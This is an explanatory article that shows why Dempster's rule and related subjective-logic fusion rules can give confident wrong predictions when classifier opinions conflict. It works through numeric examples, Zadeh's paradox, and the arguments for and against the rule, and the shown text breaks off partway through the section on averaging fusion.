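# Why fusing conflicting classifier opinions can yield confident wrong predictions, and how uncertainty should behave under disagreement

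## What is an opinion with explicit uncertainty, and when do two opinions conflict?

Information fusion combines judgements from several sources into one. The sources can be sensors, human witnesses, or classifiers, which are programs that assign a label to a case. For example, one classifier may predict a patient's diagnosis from a scan while another predicts it from the doctor's notes. A fusion rule combines the two predictions into a single belief, usually with a number for how uncertain that belief is. When the sources contradict each other, several standard rules can produce a belief that favours the wrong label and has less uncertainty than either source had alone.

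The fusion rules belong to two related theories, Dempster–Shafer theory and subjective logic. For a yes-or-no question, both describe a judgement with three numbers, whereas ordinary probability uses one.

### Three numbers in place of one

*Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2013), a book-length draft on the theory Jøsang devised, compares two probability estimates of 0.5, one that a fair coin lands heads and one that there is life on a planet in a particular solar system. We know a lot about the coin, so another hundred tosses would hardly change that estimate, but we know almost nothing about the planet, so one good observation could change that estimate a lot. A fusion rule that receives only the number 0.5 for each cannot distinguish the two cases, so it cannot give the coin estimate more weight.

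An opinion in subjective logic keeps them apart. For a label x and its negation not-x, the opinion is a triple (b, d, u). The belief b is the share of mass on x, the disbelief d is the share on not-x, and the uncertainty mass u is the share that goes to neither. The three are non-negative and sum to 1. A fourth number, the base rate a, gives the probability of x before any evidence. Together they yield the projected probability

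P = b + a·u,

which is the single probability of x that the opinion implies. The base rate decides how much of the uncertainty mass counts towards x. With a = 0.5, the coin becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the planet something close to (0, 0, 1), and P is 0.5 for both. Going from the triple to P throws information away, since infinitely many opinions share the same projected probability.

People seem to respond to the uncertainty that P leaves out. Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* discusses Daniel Ellsberg's problem of an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. When people can bet on red or on black to win $100, most choose red. When they can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow" for the same prize, most choose "black or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black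 and the second implies the reverse. Written as opinions, red is (1/3, 2/3, 0) and black is (0, 1/3, 2/3) with a base rate of 1/2. Both project to 1/3, but only black has uncertainty. In the second pair, both options project to 2/3, and people again choose the one with u = 0.

Suppose two sources examine a computer file and judge whether it is malicious. Let x be the statement that it is, with a base rate of 0.5, and suppose x is true. Source 1 is right, with the opinion (0.80, 0, 0.20). Source 2 is wrong but more certain, with the opinion (0, 0.90, 0.10). Their projected probabilities are 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.90 and 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05.

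### Opinions as amounts of evidence

The three masses also have a reading in terms of evidence. Let a source have r units of evidence for x and s units for not-x, and let W be a prior weight that sets how much evidence it takes to bring uncertainty down. The usual choice for two labels is W = 2, which gives

b = r/(r+s+2), d = s/(r+s+2), u = 2/(r+s+2).

With no evidence, u is 1. With two units it is 0.5, and with eight it is 0.2. If u is not zero, we can also calculate the evidence from the opinion, using r = 2b/u and s = 2d/u. For source 1, u = 0.20 means that r+s+2 = 10, so it has 8 units of evidence, all for x. For source 2, r+s+2 = 2/0.10 = 20, so it has 18 units, all against x.

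Each opinion then corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value of an unknown probability is. Its parameters are α = r + aW and β = s + (1−a)W, which equal r+1 and s+1 when a = 0.5 and W = 2. Source 1 corresponds to Beta(9, 1) and source 2 to Beta(1, 19). The mean of the distribution, (r+1)/(r+s+2), is the projected probability. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, note that this is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts. W = 2 is chosen for the same reason, to make the curve flat when there is no evidence.

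The width of the curve carries what the mean cannot. All three opinions below have a projected probability of 0.5.

| Evidence for x | Evidence against x | Opinion (b, d, u) | Beta distribution | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 0.29 |
| 4 | 4 | (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | Beta(5, 5) | 0.15 |
| 99 | 99 | (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) | Beta(100, 100) | 0.04 |

The formula for u uses only the sum r+s, so eight units for x and none against give u = 0.20, as do four for and four against. Uncertainty mass therefore measures how little evidence there is, regardless of whether that evidence points one way. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, call this lack of evidence vacuity and distinguish it from dissonance, their term for belief split between rival labels. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Uncertainty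 Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making*, also list vacuity and discord as different types of uncertainty.

u also does not reflect the quality of the evidence. Herd and Heinemann work with a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106. The formulas turn these counts into the opinion (0.9558, 0.0434, 0.0008), with almost no uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann then add uncertainty mass by hand, because the counts do not measure how good the test data is.

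Many classifiers choose among more than two labels. For K labels, *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues, 2025) writes e_k for the evidence for label k and S for K plus the sum of all the e_k. The belief in label k is e_k/S, and the uncertainty mass is u = K/S. This sets W = K, and with two labels the formulas reduce to those above.

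An evidential classifier is a neural network that outputs an amount of evidence for each label instead of probabilities. Its last layer uses a function such as the exponential to keep these amounts non-negative, and the formulas for b and u convert them into an opinion. This "evidence" is a quantity the network learns to produce in training rather than a count of observations.

### The two theories behind the triple

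Dempster–Shafer theory is the older of the two. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, traces it to Arthur Dempster's 1967 work on statistical inference and to Glenn Shafer, who formalised it as a theory of evidence in 1976. Its basic object is a mass function, which spreads a total of 1 over sets of possible answers rather than single answers. Dempster (2007), in *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*, gives the example of an error-prone counter that reads 5. An analyst might put mass 0.5 on the set {5}, 0.25 on {4, 5} and 0.25 on {5, 6}. The probability "for" an assertion is the total mass on sets that imply it, the probability "against" is the total on sets that exclude it, and the remainder is "don't know". For the assertion that the true count is exactly 5, these are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. A yes-or-no question has only three non-empty sets of answers,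 {x}, {not-x} and {x, not-x}, and their masses are b, d and u.

Such masses can come from a witness of known reliability. Suppose a witness who is reliable with probability 0.9 reports that the file is harmless. If the witness is reliable, the report is true. If not, the report gives no information about the file, so it may still be true. Hence 0.9 of the mass goes to not-x and 0.1 to "don't know", which is the opinion of source 2.

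Subjective logic keeps these masses and adds a base rate. In Jøsang's example of why it is needed, a stranger walks into a clinic. Before any test, the doctor has no evidence about whether this person has a certain infection, so all the mass sits on "infected or not infected". Splitting that mass evenly would make the probability of infection 0.5, which is far too high for a rare disease. If one person in a hundred carries the infection, a base rate of 0.01 gives P = 0.01, while u stays at 1 because nobody has examined this particular patient. Subjective logic also links opinions to Beta distributions, which lets an analyst compute opinions from counts. The same triple can therefore be read in two ways. Source 2, for example, can be a witness with a reliability of 0.9 or a tally of 18 observations. A single opinion gives no reason to prefer either reading, but the two readings suggest different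 arithmetic for combining two opinions.

An opinion with u = 1 is called vacuous. It corresponds to the flat distribution Beta(1, 1), and its projected probability is just the base rate. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl, 2018) gives the example of a die that may be loaded and that nobody has thrown yet. The opinion is vacuous, the base rate for each face is 1/6, and every throw adds evidence.

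An opinion with u = 0 is dogmatic. No finite r and s produce it, so it represents infinite evidence, and the base rate has no influence on it. Jøsang argues that practical opinions should never be dogmatic, since evidence is always finite. He also warns against treating ordinary probabilities as dogmatic opinions. A forecaster who announces 0.9 had no way to state uncertainty, and writing the forecast as (0.9, 0.1, 0) would imply infinite evidence.

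### Two measures of conflict

Bezirganyan and colleagues define conflict as "confident disagreement" between opinions. There are two common ways to put a number on it.

The conflict mass C comes from Dempster–Shafer theory. Multiply every mass of source 1 by every mass of source 2. The products sum to 1, and some of them pair sets that have no label in common. C is the total of those products, which for two labels is

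C = b1·d2 + d1·b2.

For the file this is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0 × 0 = 0.72. In terms of witnesses, 0.72 is the probability that both are reliable, assuming their reliabilities are independent and before comparing their statements. Because the statements contradict each other, the witnesses can't both be reliable. Dempster's rule, the theory's original fusion rule, therefore deletes the 0.72 of mass and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

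Dempster regards conflict, C, as neither uniformly good nor bad. He points out that ordinary Bayesian inference, recast in his terms, typically has a C near 1, which only reflects the possibilities that the data rule out. A large C becomes a reason to challenge the inputs when, taken separately, they lead to contradictory conclusions, as the two opinions on the file do.

The other measure is the degree of conflict, which *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015) introduced to decide how far contradictory advice should lower a listener's trust in the advisers. It multiplies the distance between the projected probabilities, which for two labels is |P1 − P2|, by the conjunctive certainty (1−u1)(1−u2), which is high only if both opinions are certain. The method first scales down each opinion by the listener's trust in its source, so full trust in both sources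 leaves the opinions unchanged. For the file, the distance is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 and the conjunctive certainty is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, so the degree of conflict is 0.85 × 0.72 = 0.612.

Both calculations give 0.72 because, in this example, each source puts all its committed mass on one label and the two labels are opposite, so every product of committed masses conflicts. The two measures can differ for other pairs of opinions.

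| Opinion 1 | Opinion 2 | Conflict mass C | Distance of P | Conjunctive certainty | Degree of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0, 0.20) | (0, 0.90, 0.10) | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.612 |
| (0.80, 0, 0.20) | (0, 0.10, 0.90) | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.036 |
| (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.405 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| (0.90, 0, 0.10) | (0.20, 0, 0.80) | 0 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.063 |

Two identical opinions with evenly split belief have a conflict mass C of 0.405, even though their degree of conflict is zero, because C counts the split within each opinion as conflict between them. In the last row, neither source has any belief in not-x, so C is zero, but the degree of conflict is slightly positive because one source supports x more strongly than the other. The degree of conflict is better for detecting disagreement between sources, and C matters mainly because Dempster's rule operates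 on it.

Both measures stay small when either source is uncertain, because neither can exceed (1−u1)(1−u2). If either opinion is vacuous, both measures are zero. Uncertainty also lowers the degree of conflict in a second way, by pulling the projected probability towards the base rate. At a = 0.5, P can lie no further than (1−u)/2 from 0.5. In the first two rows of the table, source 2 leans entirely towards not-x, but raising its uncertainty from 0.10 to 0.90 reduces C from 0.72 to 0.08, a factor of 9, and the degree of conflict from 0.612 to 0.036, a factor of 17. Jøsang and colleagues justify this tolerance by arguing that uncertain opinions carry little weight in fusion anyway.

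Two opinions can also conflict strongly when neither source is misleading. Jøsang and colleagues mention short samples from a random process, in which events may cluster, and systems that change between observations. Neither explanation applies to the file, because both sources judge the same object at the same time. At least one of them must therefore be misleading, but both measures are symmetric in the two opinions, so a value of 0.72 or 0.612 does not indicate which.

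## How does Dempster's rule turn disagreement into a confident wrong answer?

To fuse two opinions, Dempster's rule multiplies every mass of one source by every mass of the other, deletes the products that pair incompatible labels, and divides the remaining products by their total so that they sum to 1. In the malicious file example, source 1 has mass on x and on "don't know", and source 2 has mass on not-x and on "don't know", so only four products are above zero.

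| | Source 2: not-x (0.90) | Source 2: don't know (0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1: x (0.80) | 0.72, conflict, deleted | 0.08, goes to x |
| Source 1: don't know (0.20) | 0.18, goes to not-x | 0.02, stays at "don't know" |

Deleting the conflict mass C = 0.72 leaves 0.28, and dividing by 0.28 gives

b = 0.08/0.28 = 0.286, d = 0.18/0.28 = 0.643, u = 0.02/0.28 = 0.071.

The file is malicious, but the fused opinion favours "harmless" by more than two to one, and its projected probability for x is only 0.32. Its uncertainty is 0.071, lower than source 1's 0.20 and source 2's 0.10. The disagreement changes the split between b and d, with disbelief falling from source 2's 0.90 to 0.643, but it does not raise u. Anyone who uses only u to decide which files need a second check would therefore trust the fused opinion more than either source's opinion.

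For any two opinions on a yes-or-no question, the rule is

b = (b1·b2 + b1·u2 + u1·b2)/(1−C)

d = (d1·d2 + d1·u2 + u1·d2)/(1−C)

u = u1·u2/(1−C).

The deletion follows from ordinary probability if we again treat the sources as independent witnesses. The table then gives a probability of 0.72 that both are reliable, 0.08 that only the first is, 0.18 that only the second is, and 0.02 that neither is. Sources that contradict each other can't both be reliable, so conditioning on the contradiction removes the 0.72 and divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.28. Shafer justified the rule with a similar story about messages in randomly chosen codes, where we discard any pair of codes that would make two true messages contradict each other.

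This derivation also explains why u falls. Learning of the contradiction raises the probability that each source is unreliable, from 0.20 to 0.714 (0.643 + 0.071) for source 1 and from 0.10 to 0.357 for source 2. However, a single source's u is the probability that it is unreliable, while the fused u is the probability that both sources are, which is lower even after the contradiction.

### The fused uncertainty never exceeds the smaller input

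The file is not a special case. Let A = b1·b2 + d1·d2 be the total of the products in which both sources back the same label. The rule keeps A and every product that involves "don't know", so

1 − C = A + (1−u1)·u2 + u1·(1−u2) + u1·u2 = A + u1 + u2 − u1·u2.

The fused uncertainty is therefore

u = u1·u2 / (A + u1 + u2 − u1·u2).

The denominator equals A + u2 + u1·(1−u2), which is at least u2, so u is at most u1. By symmetry, u is also at most u2. The fused u equals the smaller of u1 and u2 only if one source is vacuous and adds nothing, or is dogmatic and makes u zero. Otherwise it is strictly smaller than both, however much the sources disagree.

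Conflict does raise the fused u within this limit. If source 2 had put its 0.90 on x instead, A would be 0.72, C would be zero and the fused u would be 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. Because the sources contradict each other, it is 0.071, about three and a half times as much. This is also the highest value that any two opinions with uncertainties of 0.20 and 0.10 can produce, because A is already zero. When both sources have the same uncertainty u, the fused uncertainty is at most u/(2−u), which is only slightly more than half of u when u is small. For example, two sources that completely contradict each other, each with an uncertainty of 0.10, give a fused uncertainty of 0.053.

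This resolves an apparent inconsistency in *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Their method trains one evidential classifier per view and fuses the opinions with a reduced form of Dempster's rule. The reduced form allows mass only on single labels and on "don't know", whereas the full rule allows it on any set of labels, up to 2^K sets for K labels. Han and colleagues write that when two views conflict, "both C and u will accordingly increase", but they also prove in Proposition 3.3 that adding an opinion never increases u. Both claims are true because they use different baselines. For the file, u is higher after fusing two conflicting sources than after fusing two equally certain sources that agree (0.071 against 0.02), but lower than in the original opinion (0.20). Someone who uses the system sees only the inputs and the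 output, so they can only compare the fused opinion with the original one, and they see uncertainty fall.

Han and colleagues present the result as one of four propositions supporting the rule. The other three offer less protection than they may seem to.

Under Proposition 3.1, belief in the true label will not fall if the new source's belief in that label is at least as large as the original source's largest belief in any label. The file does not meet this condition, whichever source is added second. If source 2 is added, its belief in x is 0, which is less than source 1's 0.80. If source 1 is added, its belief in x is 0.80, which is less than source 2's largest belief, 0.90.

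Proposition 3.2 limits the damage that a bad source can do. If the original opinion has belief b in the true label and uncertainty u, and the newcomer has uncertainty v, the loss of belief is at most

b·(1+u)(1−v) / (1 + u(1−v)).

If source 1 is the original opinion, with b = 0.80 and u = 0.20, adding a source with an uncertainty of 0.90 can lower b by at most 0.094. Source 2 has an uncertainty of only 0.10, which raises the limit to 0.73, and the actual loss is 0.51. The protection therefore depends on the bad source having high uncertainty. By Proposition 3.4, the fused u rises with the u of either input, so fusing two uncertain views gives an uncertain result. None of the four propositions protects against a wrong source with low uncertainty.

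### The source with the lower uncertainty wins

When two sources back opposite labels and neither splits its belief, the fused beliefs are in the ratio

b : d = b1·u2 : d2·u1.

For the file this is 0.08 : 0.18, or 4 to 9. Dividing both sides by u1·u2 turns the ratio into b1/u1 : d2/u2. Since b1 = 1 − u1, the first term equals 1/u1 − 1, which grows as u1 shrinks, and the second term depends on u2 in the same way. The class backed by the source that reports less uncertainty therefore always gets more belief, whether or not that source is right. The two sources have 8 and 18 units of evidence, which is the same 4 to 9 ratio, and for such a pair cumulative fusion, which adds evidence, gives the same result as Dempster's rule.

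Han and colleagues count it as a merit of the rule that, when only one view has low uncertainty, the result depends only on that view. This is sensible when low uncertainty goes with accuracy, for example when a blurred camera's classifier outputs high uncertainty, but it fails when the blurred camera's classifier is the confident one.

If both sources are very confident, b1 and d2 are close to 1, so the ratio is close to u2 : u1. The winner then depends on tiny differences in uncertainty, as the last two rows of this table show.

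| Source 1 | Source 2 | C | Fused b | Fused d | Fused u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0, 0.20) | (0, 0.90, 0.10) | 0.72 | 0.286 | 0.643 | 0.071 |
| (0.90, 0, 0.10) | (0, 0.90, 0.10) | 0.81 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.053 |
| (0.99, 0, 0.01) | (0, 0.999, 0.001) | 0.989 | 0.090 | 0.909 | 0.0009 |
| (0.999, 0, 0.001) | (0, 0.99, 0.01) | 0.989 | 0.909 | 0.090 | 0.0009 |

In the third row, each source commits at least 99% of its mass to one label, but the labels are opposite. The rule deletes 98.9% of the product mass and multiplies the remaining 1.1% by 91. Source 2's uncertainty is only 0.009 lower than source 1's, but it is a tenth of the size, so not-x ends up with ten times the mass of x. Swapping the two uncertainties, as in the last row, reverses the answer. Yet a person shown 0.99 and 0.999 would probably call the sources equally sure and conclude that one of them must be badly wrong.

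This is more worrying with an evidential classifier, because it learns in training how much evidence to output. The third row corresponds to 198 units of evidence against 1,998. A tenfold difference like this may mean that one network received much clearer data, or just that training left it with larger outputs, and Dempster's rule treats both cases alike.

When two equally confident sources disagree, Dempster's rule gives an uncertain result, but when one source is more confident than the other, the result can still be confident. Usama and Jung (2026), in *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*, recognise emotions from speech, text, video and bodily signals, and argue that genuine conflict lowers the fused confidence. Their example fuses the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.1 and 0.9, which gives 0.5 and 0.5. If the second source instead gives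 0.01 and 0.99, the same formula gives 0.083 and 0.917. The fused confidence is lower than the second source's 0.99, but few people would take 0.917 as a warning that the sources contradict each other.

The rule is undefined when two dogmatic sources contradict each other. With (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), C is 1, all the remaining products are zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. There is no natural value to use instead, because the limit depends on how the two uncertainties approach zero. If they stay equal as they shrink, the fused opinion approaches an even split. If source 2's uncertainty stays at a tenth of source 1's, the fused opinion approaches ten to one for not-x. Any other ratio is also possible.

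Usama and Jung avoid the division by zero by capping the total evidence of each source at 1,000 units, which keeps u above zero. The cap also weakens the effect of extreme confidence. In the third row of the table, it would cut source 2's evidence from 1,998 units to 1,000 and the fused disbelief from 0.909 to 0.833. But the fused opinion would still favor the more confident source, and its u of 0.0017 would still be lower than that of either source. The cap would leave most cases unchanged, since Usama and Jung measured typical evidence of about 100 units.

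### Zadeh's three diagnoses

The best-known objection to the rule comes from a 1979 memo in which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh imagined two doctors examining the same patient. Daniel's *Several Notes on Belief Combination* discusses a version in which one doctor gives a mass of 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while the other gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The doctors' opinions are compatible only where both choose tumour, and the product of those masses is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule deletes everything else, so C is 0.9999, and it rescales the 0.0001 to 1. The fused opinion is that the patient certainly has a brain tumour, which both doctors considered very unlikely.

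The result hardly depends on the exact numbers. *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example* (Dezert, Tchamova and Han) uses 0.90 and 0.10 and also gets a belief of 1 in the tumour.

In the file example, one source was confident in the winning label, whereas in Zadeh's example both sources had nearly excluded it. Fusion still gives that label far more belief than either source did. This requires a third label. With only two labels, the opinions (0.99, 0.01, 0) and (0.01, 0.99, 0) fuse to an even split.

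Zadeh's result also depends on sources that leave almost no mass on "don't know". Suppose each doctor moves just 0.01 from the favoured diagnosis to "don't know". Each favoured diagnosis now keeps some mass after fusion because it is compatible with the other doctor's "don't know". The fused masses are 0.49 for concussion, 0.49 for meningitis, 0.015 for the tumour (down from 1) and 0.005 for "don't know". Since evidential classifiers always keep some uncertainty, they are less prone to Zadeh's result than classifiers that output plain probabilities.

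But uncertainty still falls to 0.005, half of what each doctor reported. Uncertainty also falls in a more detailed version by Daniel, who suggests that the original masses may not have recorded the doctors' beliefs well. In his version, the first doctor gives 0.89 to concussion, 0.01 to the tumour and 0.10 to "don't know". The second gives 0.80 to meningitis, 0.01 to the tumour, 0.05 to "meningitis or tumour" and 0.14 to "don't know". Dempster's rule yields 0.550 for concussion, 0.353 for meningitis, 0.013 for the tumour, 0.022 for "meningitis or tumour" and 0.062 for "don't know".

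Daniel sees nothing counterintuitive in these numbers, and the absurd tumour diagnosis is gone. However, the fused result favours the doctor who put less mass on "don't know", and the fused mass on "don't know" is 0.062, lower than either doctor's (0.10 and 0.14). Removing Zadeh's paradox therefore does not remove the behaviour seen in the file example.

### Is the rule at fault, or the inputs?

Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, calls Dempster's rule the most controversial part of the theory. Zadeh had conjectured that some pieces of evidence cannot be combined. In response, Yen proposes a different interpretation of the masses, under which Zadeh's conjecture does not restrict the rule.

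The more common defence is that the rule requires independent and reliable sources. Daniel, citing a 2005 paper by Rolf Haenni, applies this to the doctors. If both are reliable, the first has ruled out meningitis, because none of that doctor's mass allows for it, and the second has ruled out concussion. The tumour is the only diagnosis left, so a belief of 1 is correct, however surprising. If the doctors are only partly reliable, we cannot accept the result, but the masses were already wrong because they didn't allow for the doctors making mistakes.

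Jøsang defends a narrower use of the rule, as a way to combine constraints, which is why subjective logic calls it belief constraint fusion. Suppose two friends are choosing between three films. One gives 0.99 to the first film and 0.01 to the second, and the other gives 0.99 to the third and 0.01 to the second. It makes sense to choose the second film because it is the only one both would watch. The numbers are Zadeh's, but here they describe what each friend will accept rather than what each thinks is true. If the friends have no film in common, the rule is undefined, which is also right because they will not go to the cinema together. This justification does not apply to two classifiers judging a file, because they are estimating a fact.

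Dempster's rule also requires independent beliefs, and sources can fail this requirement even when they don't influence each other. Daniel gives the example of several sensors that measure one property of a product at the same time. They all observe the same evidence, so he counts the resulting beliefs as fully dependent. He says people often make the mistake of treating such beliefs as independent. An X-ray and a laboratory test, however, may count as independent because they provide different information about the patient. Classifiers that read different views of a case can resemble either example, depending on how much the views share.

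The critics reply that the rule misbehaves even when its conditions hold. In *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* (2012), Tchamova and Dezert constructed a case with three possible diagnoses, A, B and C (a label here, not the conflict mass). With one choice of numbers, source 1 gives 0.6 to A and 0.4 to "A or B", while source 2 gives 0.8 to C, 0.1 to "A or B" and 0.1 to "don't know". The conflict mass is 0.8, and the fused opinion is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for "A or B", the same as source 1's opinion. Source 2's opinion has no effect, even though it strongly favors C. If source 2 instead gives only 0.05 to C and spreads the rest over "A or B" and "don't know", the conflict falls to 0.05 but the result is the same, so the example can't be dismissed as a problem of high conflict. Tchamova and Dezert call source 1's control over the result "dictatorial power".

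Tchamova and Dezert also anticipate and reject the reply that, if source 1 is reliable and has excluded C, we should delete C, and what remains of source 2's opinion does not distinguish between A and B. They call this argument fallacious because source 1 has only partial knowledge, so its exclusion of C is conditional on that knowledge. The argument also uses source 1 to correct source 2, they argue, although the two are supposed to be equally reliable. They add that if each source could exclude labels with absolute certainty, two sources in total conflict would both possess the absolute truth, which is impossible.

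The two sides mean different things by "reliable". Daniel means that the masses are correct as stated, including the zeros. If a source gives no mass to either C or "don't know", then C is impossible, and it is logical to ignore source 2's support for it. Tchamova and Dezert mean that neither source deserves more weight than the other, and in that sense the result is unfair. Tchamova and Dezert's sense seems closer to how people use classifiers. When a classifier gives a label zero, it has usually found no support for that label, which is much weaker than showing that the label is impossible.

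Daniel defends Dempster's rule, but he says that inputs in real applications are often only partly independent and partly reliable, and he does not recommend the rule for such inputs when they conflict strongly. So Daniel and the rule's critics would both advise against using it on two contradictory classifiers whose reliability nobody has established.

Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a physical experiment. They designed a circuit with three lights, one for each of Zadeh's diagnoses, and two branches, one for each doctor. The first branch sends about 32.5 milliamps through light A, none through B and 3.6 through C, which matches masses of 0.9, 0 and 0.1. The second branch swaps A and B. With both branches on, the lights' shares of the current are about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, whereas Dempster's rule gives 0, 0 and 1. They conclude that the rule contradicts natural fusion.

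This is weak evidence. Currents from two branches add up, so the circuit computes an average by design, and the reported results come from circuit-simulation software. The experiment shows that Dempster's rule differs from averaging, which was not in dispute, but it cannot show which method is right for combining the opinions of doctors or classifiers.

### Falling uncertainty as a guarantee

Researchers still present the fall in uncertainty as a strength. *Compass* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that finds cracks in roads and buildings by labelling each pixel as crack or background. The network combines several kinds of image, such as colour, infrared and depth, and is meant to work when some of them are missing. A theorem in an appendix, "Monotonic Uncertainty Decrease under DS Combination", states that if C is below 1 and each source has some evidence, the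 fused uncertainty is strictly lower than either source's.

The proof is essentially the one given earlier. To show that u is less than u1, Liu and colleagues need u2 < 1−C. They expand 1−C as above and subtract u2 from both sides, which leaves

0 < A + u1·(1−u2).

This always holds because u1 is positive and u2 is below 1. They extend it by induction to any number of sources fused one after another. They conclude that a missing image type only slows the decline of uncertainty, does not worsen "the fusion quality", and leaves a guaranteed lower bound on reliability.

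The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion about reliability does not follow from it. A is the only term that depends on whether the sources agree, and the proof requires only that A is not negative, so it still holds when A is zero and the sources completely contradict each other. The malicious file satisfies every condition of the theorem, so its fused uncertainty falls to 0.071, but its fused label is wrong.

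Adding more sources makes this worse. Suppose the sources are independent and always split evenly between the two opinions on the file.

| Sources on each side | Fused b | Fused d | Fused u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.643 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.798 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.889 | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.970 | 0.00001 |

With ten sources split five against five, the fused belief in the wrong label is 0.970, higher than any single source's 0.90, and the uncertainty is practically zero. Dempster's rule multiplies the uncertainties of sources that agree, so a twofold difference in uncertainty between single sources becomes a 32-fold difference between the two groups. The theorem correctly describes the decline in uncertainty, but uncertainty declines because there are more sources, even though the panel is as divided as it was at the start.

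The guarantee is questionable even for missing images, the case it was written for. Compass fills in the features of a missing image from the available ones before fusion. The evidence layer always outputs a positive amount, so by the theorem the filled-in features also lower the uncertainty of the Dempster fusion, although no camera has supplied new information. If the missing image were left out instead, u would be higher, which is reasonable. The complete network blends the Dempster result with a simpler sum of evidence, in learned proportions, and the theorem does not cover the blend. The network then uses the fused uncertainty to set how strongly it suppresses unreliable features, so an uncertainty that is too low would let more of them through.

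Usama and Jung make a similar argument from measurements. On a set of Korean conversations, their average uncertainty ranged from 0.176 for text to 0.263 for bodily signals, and fell to 0.086 after fusion. They take this as validation that combining the signals reduces the ambiguity of each. But the bound applies to every case, so the average after fusion had to be below 0.176 regardless of whether the signals agreed or the fused labels were right. They also state that fused uncertainty falls below that of the individual signals "under low conflict", but it does so at any level of conflict short of total.

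## Do the other fusion rules of subjective logic avoid the problem?

Most of the other fusion rules in subjective logic convert each opinion into units of evidence, combine the units, and convert the result back into an opinion. In the malicious file example, source 1 has 8 units for x and source 2 has 18 units against it. Every rule below still favours the wrong label, which is hard to avoid when the wrong source has more than twice as much evidence. The rules differ mainly in the fused uncertainty, which ranges from 0.071 to 0.74.

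### Adding the evidence

Cumulative fusion adds the sources' evidence, so r = r1 + r2 and s = s1 + s2. In terms of opinions, the rule is

b = (b1·u2 + b2·u1)/(u1 + u2 − u1·u2)

d = (d1·u2 + d2·u1)/(u1 + u2 − u1·u2)

u = u1·u2/(u1 + u2 − u1·u2).

For the file, the evidence adds up to 26 units, and the prior weight of 2 brings the total to 28. The fused opinion is (8/28, 18/28, 2/28) = (0.286, 0.643, 0.071), exactly what Dempster's rule gives.

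The two rules give the same result here because the sources put no belief on the same outcome. Dempster's rule has the extra terms b1·b2 and d1·d2 in its numerators, and their sum, A, in its denominator. When one source backs only x and the other only not-x, these terms are zero, which leaves the formulas above. The rules give different results when the sources agree. If source 2 had put its 0.90 on x, Dempster's rule would give u = 0.02. Cumulative fusion would still give 0.071, because its u depends only on the total evidence, which would still be 26 units, and not on whether the sources conflict.

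Jøsang (2018), in *Categories of Belief Fusion*, recommends the rule for sources with independent evidence, such as fingerprint, voice and face sensors that authenticate a person, or witnesses who say whether they saw the accused at the crime scene. In such cases the rule is meant to reduce uncertainty, because each source adds observations that the others did not make.

People who label training data often disagree, for example about whether a post is hate speech. In *Subjective Logic Encodings*, Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025) discount each annotator's opinion for reliability, combine the opinions with cumulative fusion, and train a network to predict the result. They note that u tends to zero as more opinions are added. In synthetic tests with ten annotators and five classes, their method recovered the true label distribution better than majority voting or averaging the votes. However,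 the truth in these tests was itself a distribution over labels, so a split result with little uncertainty could be correct, whereas the file is either malicious or not.

Cumulative fusion removes Zadeh's paradox. For the two doctors, Jøsang calculates 0.495 for each favoured diagnosis and 0.010 for the tumour. Bezirganyan and colleagues report that designers of multi-view classifiers switched from Dempster's rule to cumulative fusion for this reason. But the switch makes no difference for the file or for any other pair of sources that share no belief.

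### Averaging the evidence

Averaging fusion divides the summed evidence by the number of sources. For two sources,

b = (b1·u2 + b2·u1)/(u1 + u2)

d = (d1·u2 + d2·u1)/(u1 + u2)

u = 2·u1·u2/(u1 + u2).

The file now has 4 units for x and 9 against, which gives (4/15, 9/15, 2/15) = (0.267, 0.600, 0.133). The ratio of belief to disbelief is still 4 to 9, but there is half as much evidence, so u is higher.

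Jøsang intends this rule for sources that judge the same evidence, such as the members of a jury. More jurors add no evidence, so fusing identical opinions should return the same opinion. A vacuous opinion still counts in the average, so averaging source 1's opinion with a vacuous one halves its 8 units of evidence to 4 and raises u from 0.20 to 0.333.

The averaged u is the harmonic mean of the individual uncertainties, as Bezirganyan and colleagues prove. A source with uncertainty u1 has 2/u1 − 2 units of evidence. Averaging two such amounts and converting back gives

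1/u = (1/u1 + 1/u2)/2,

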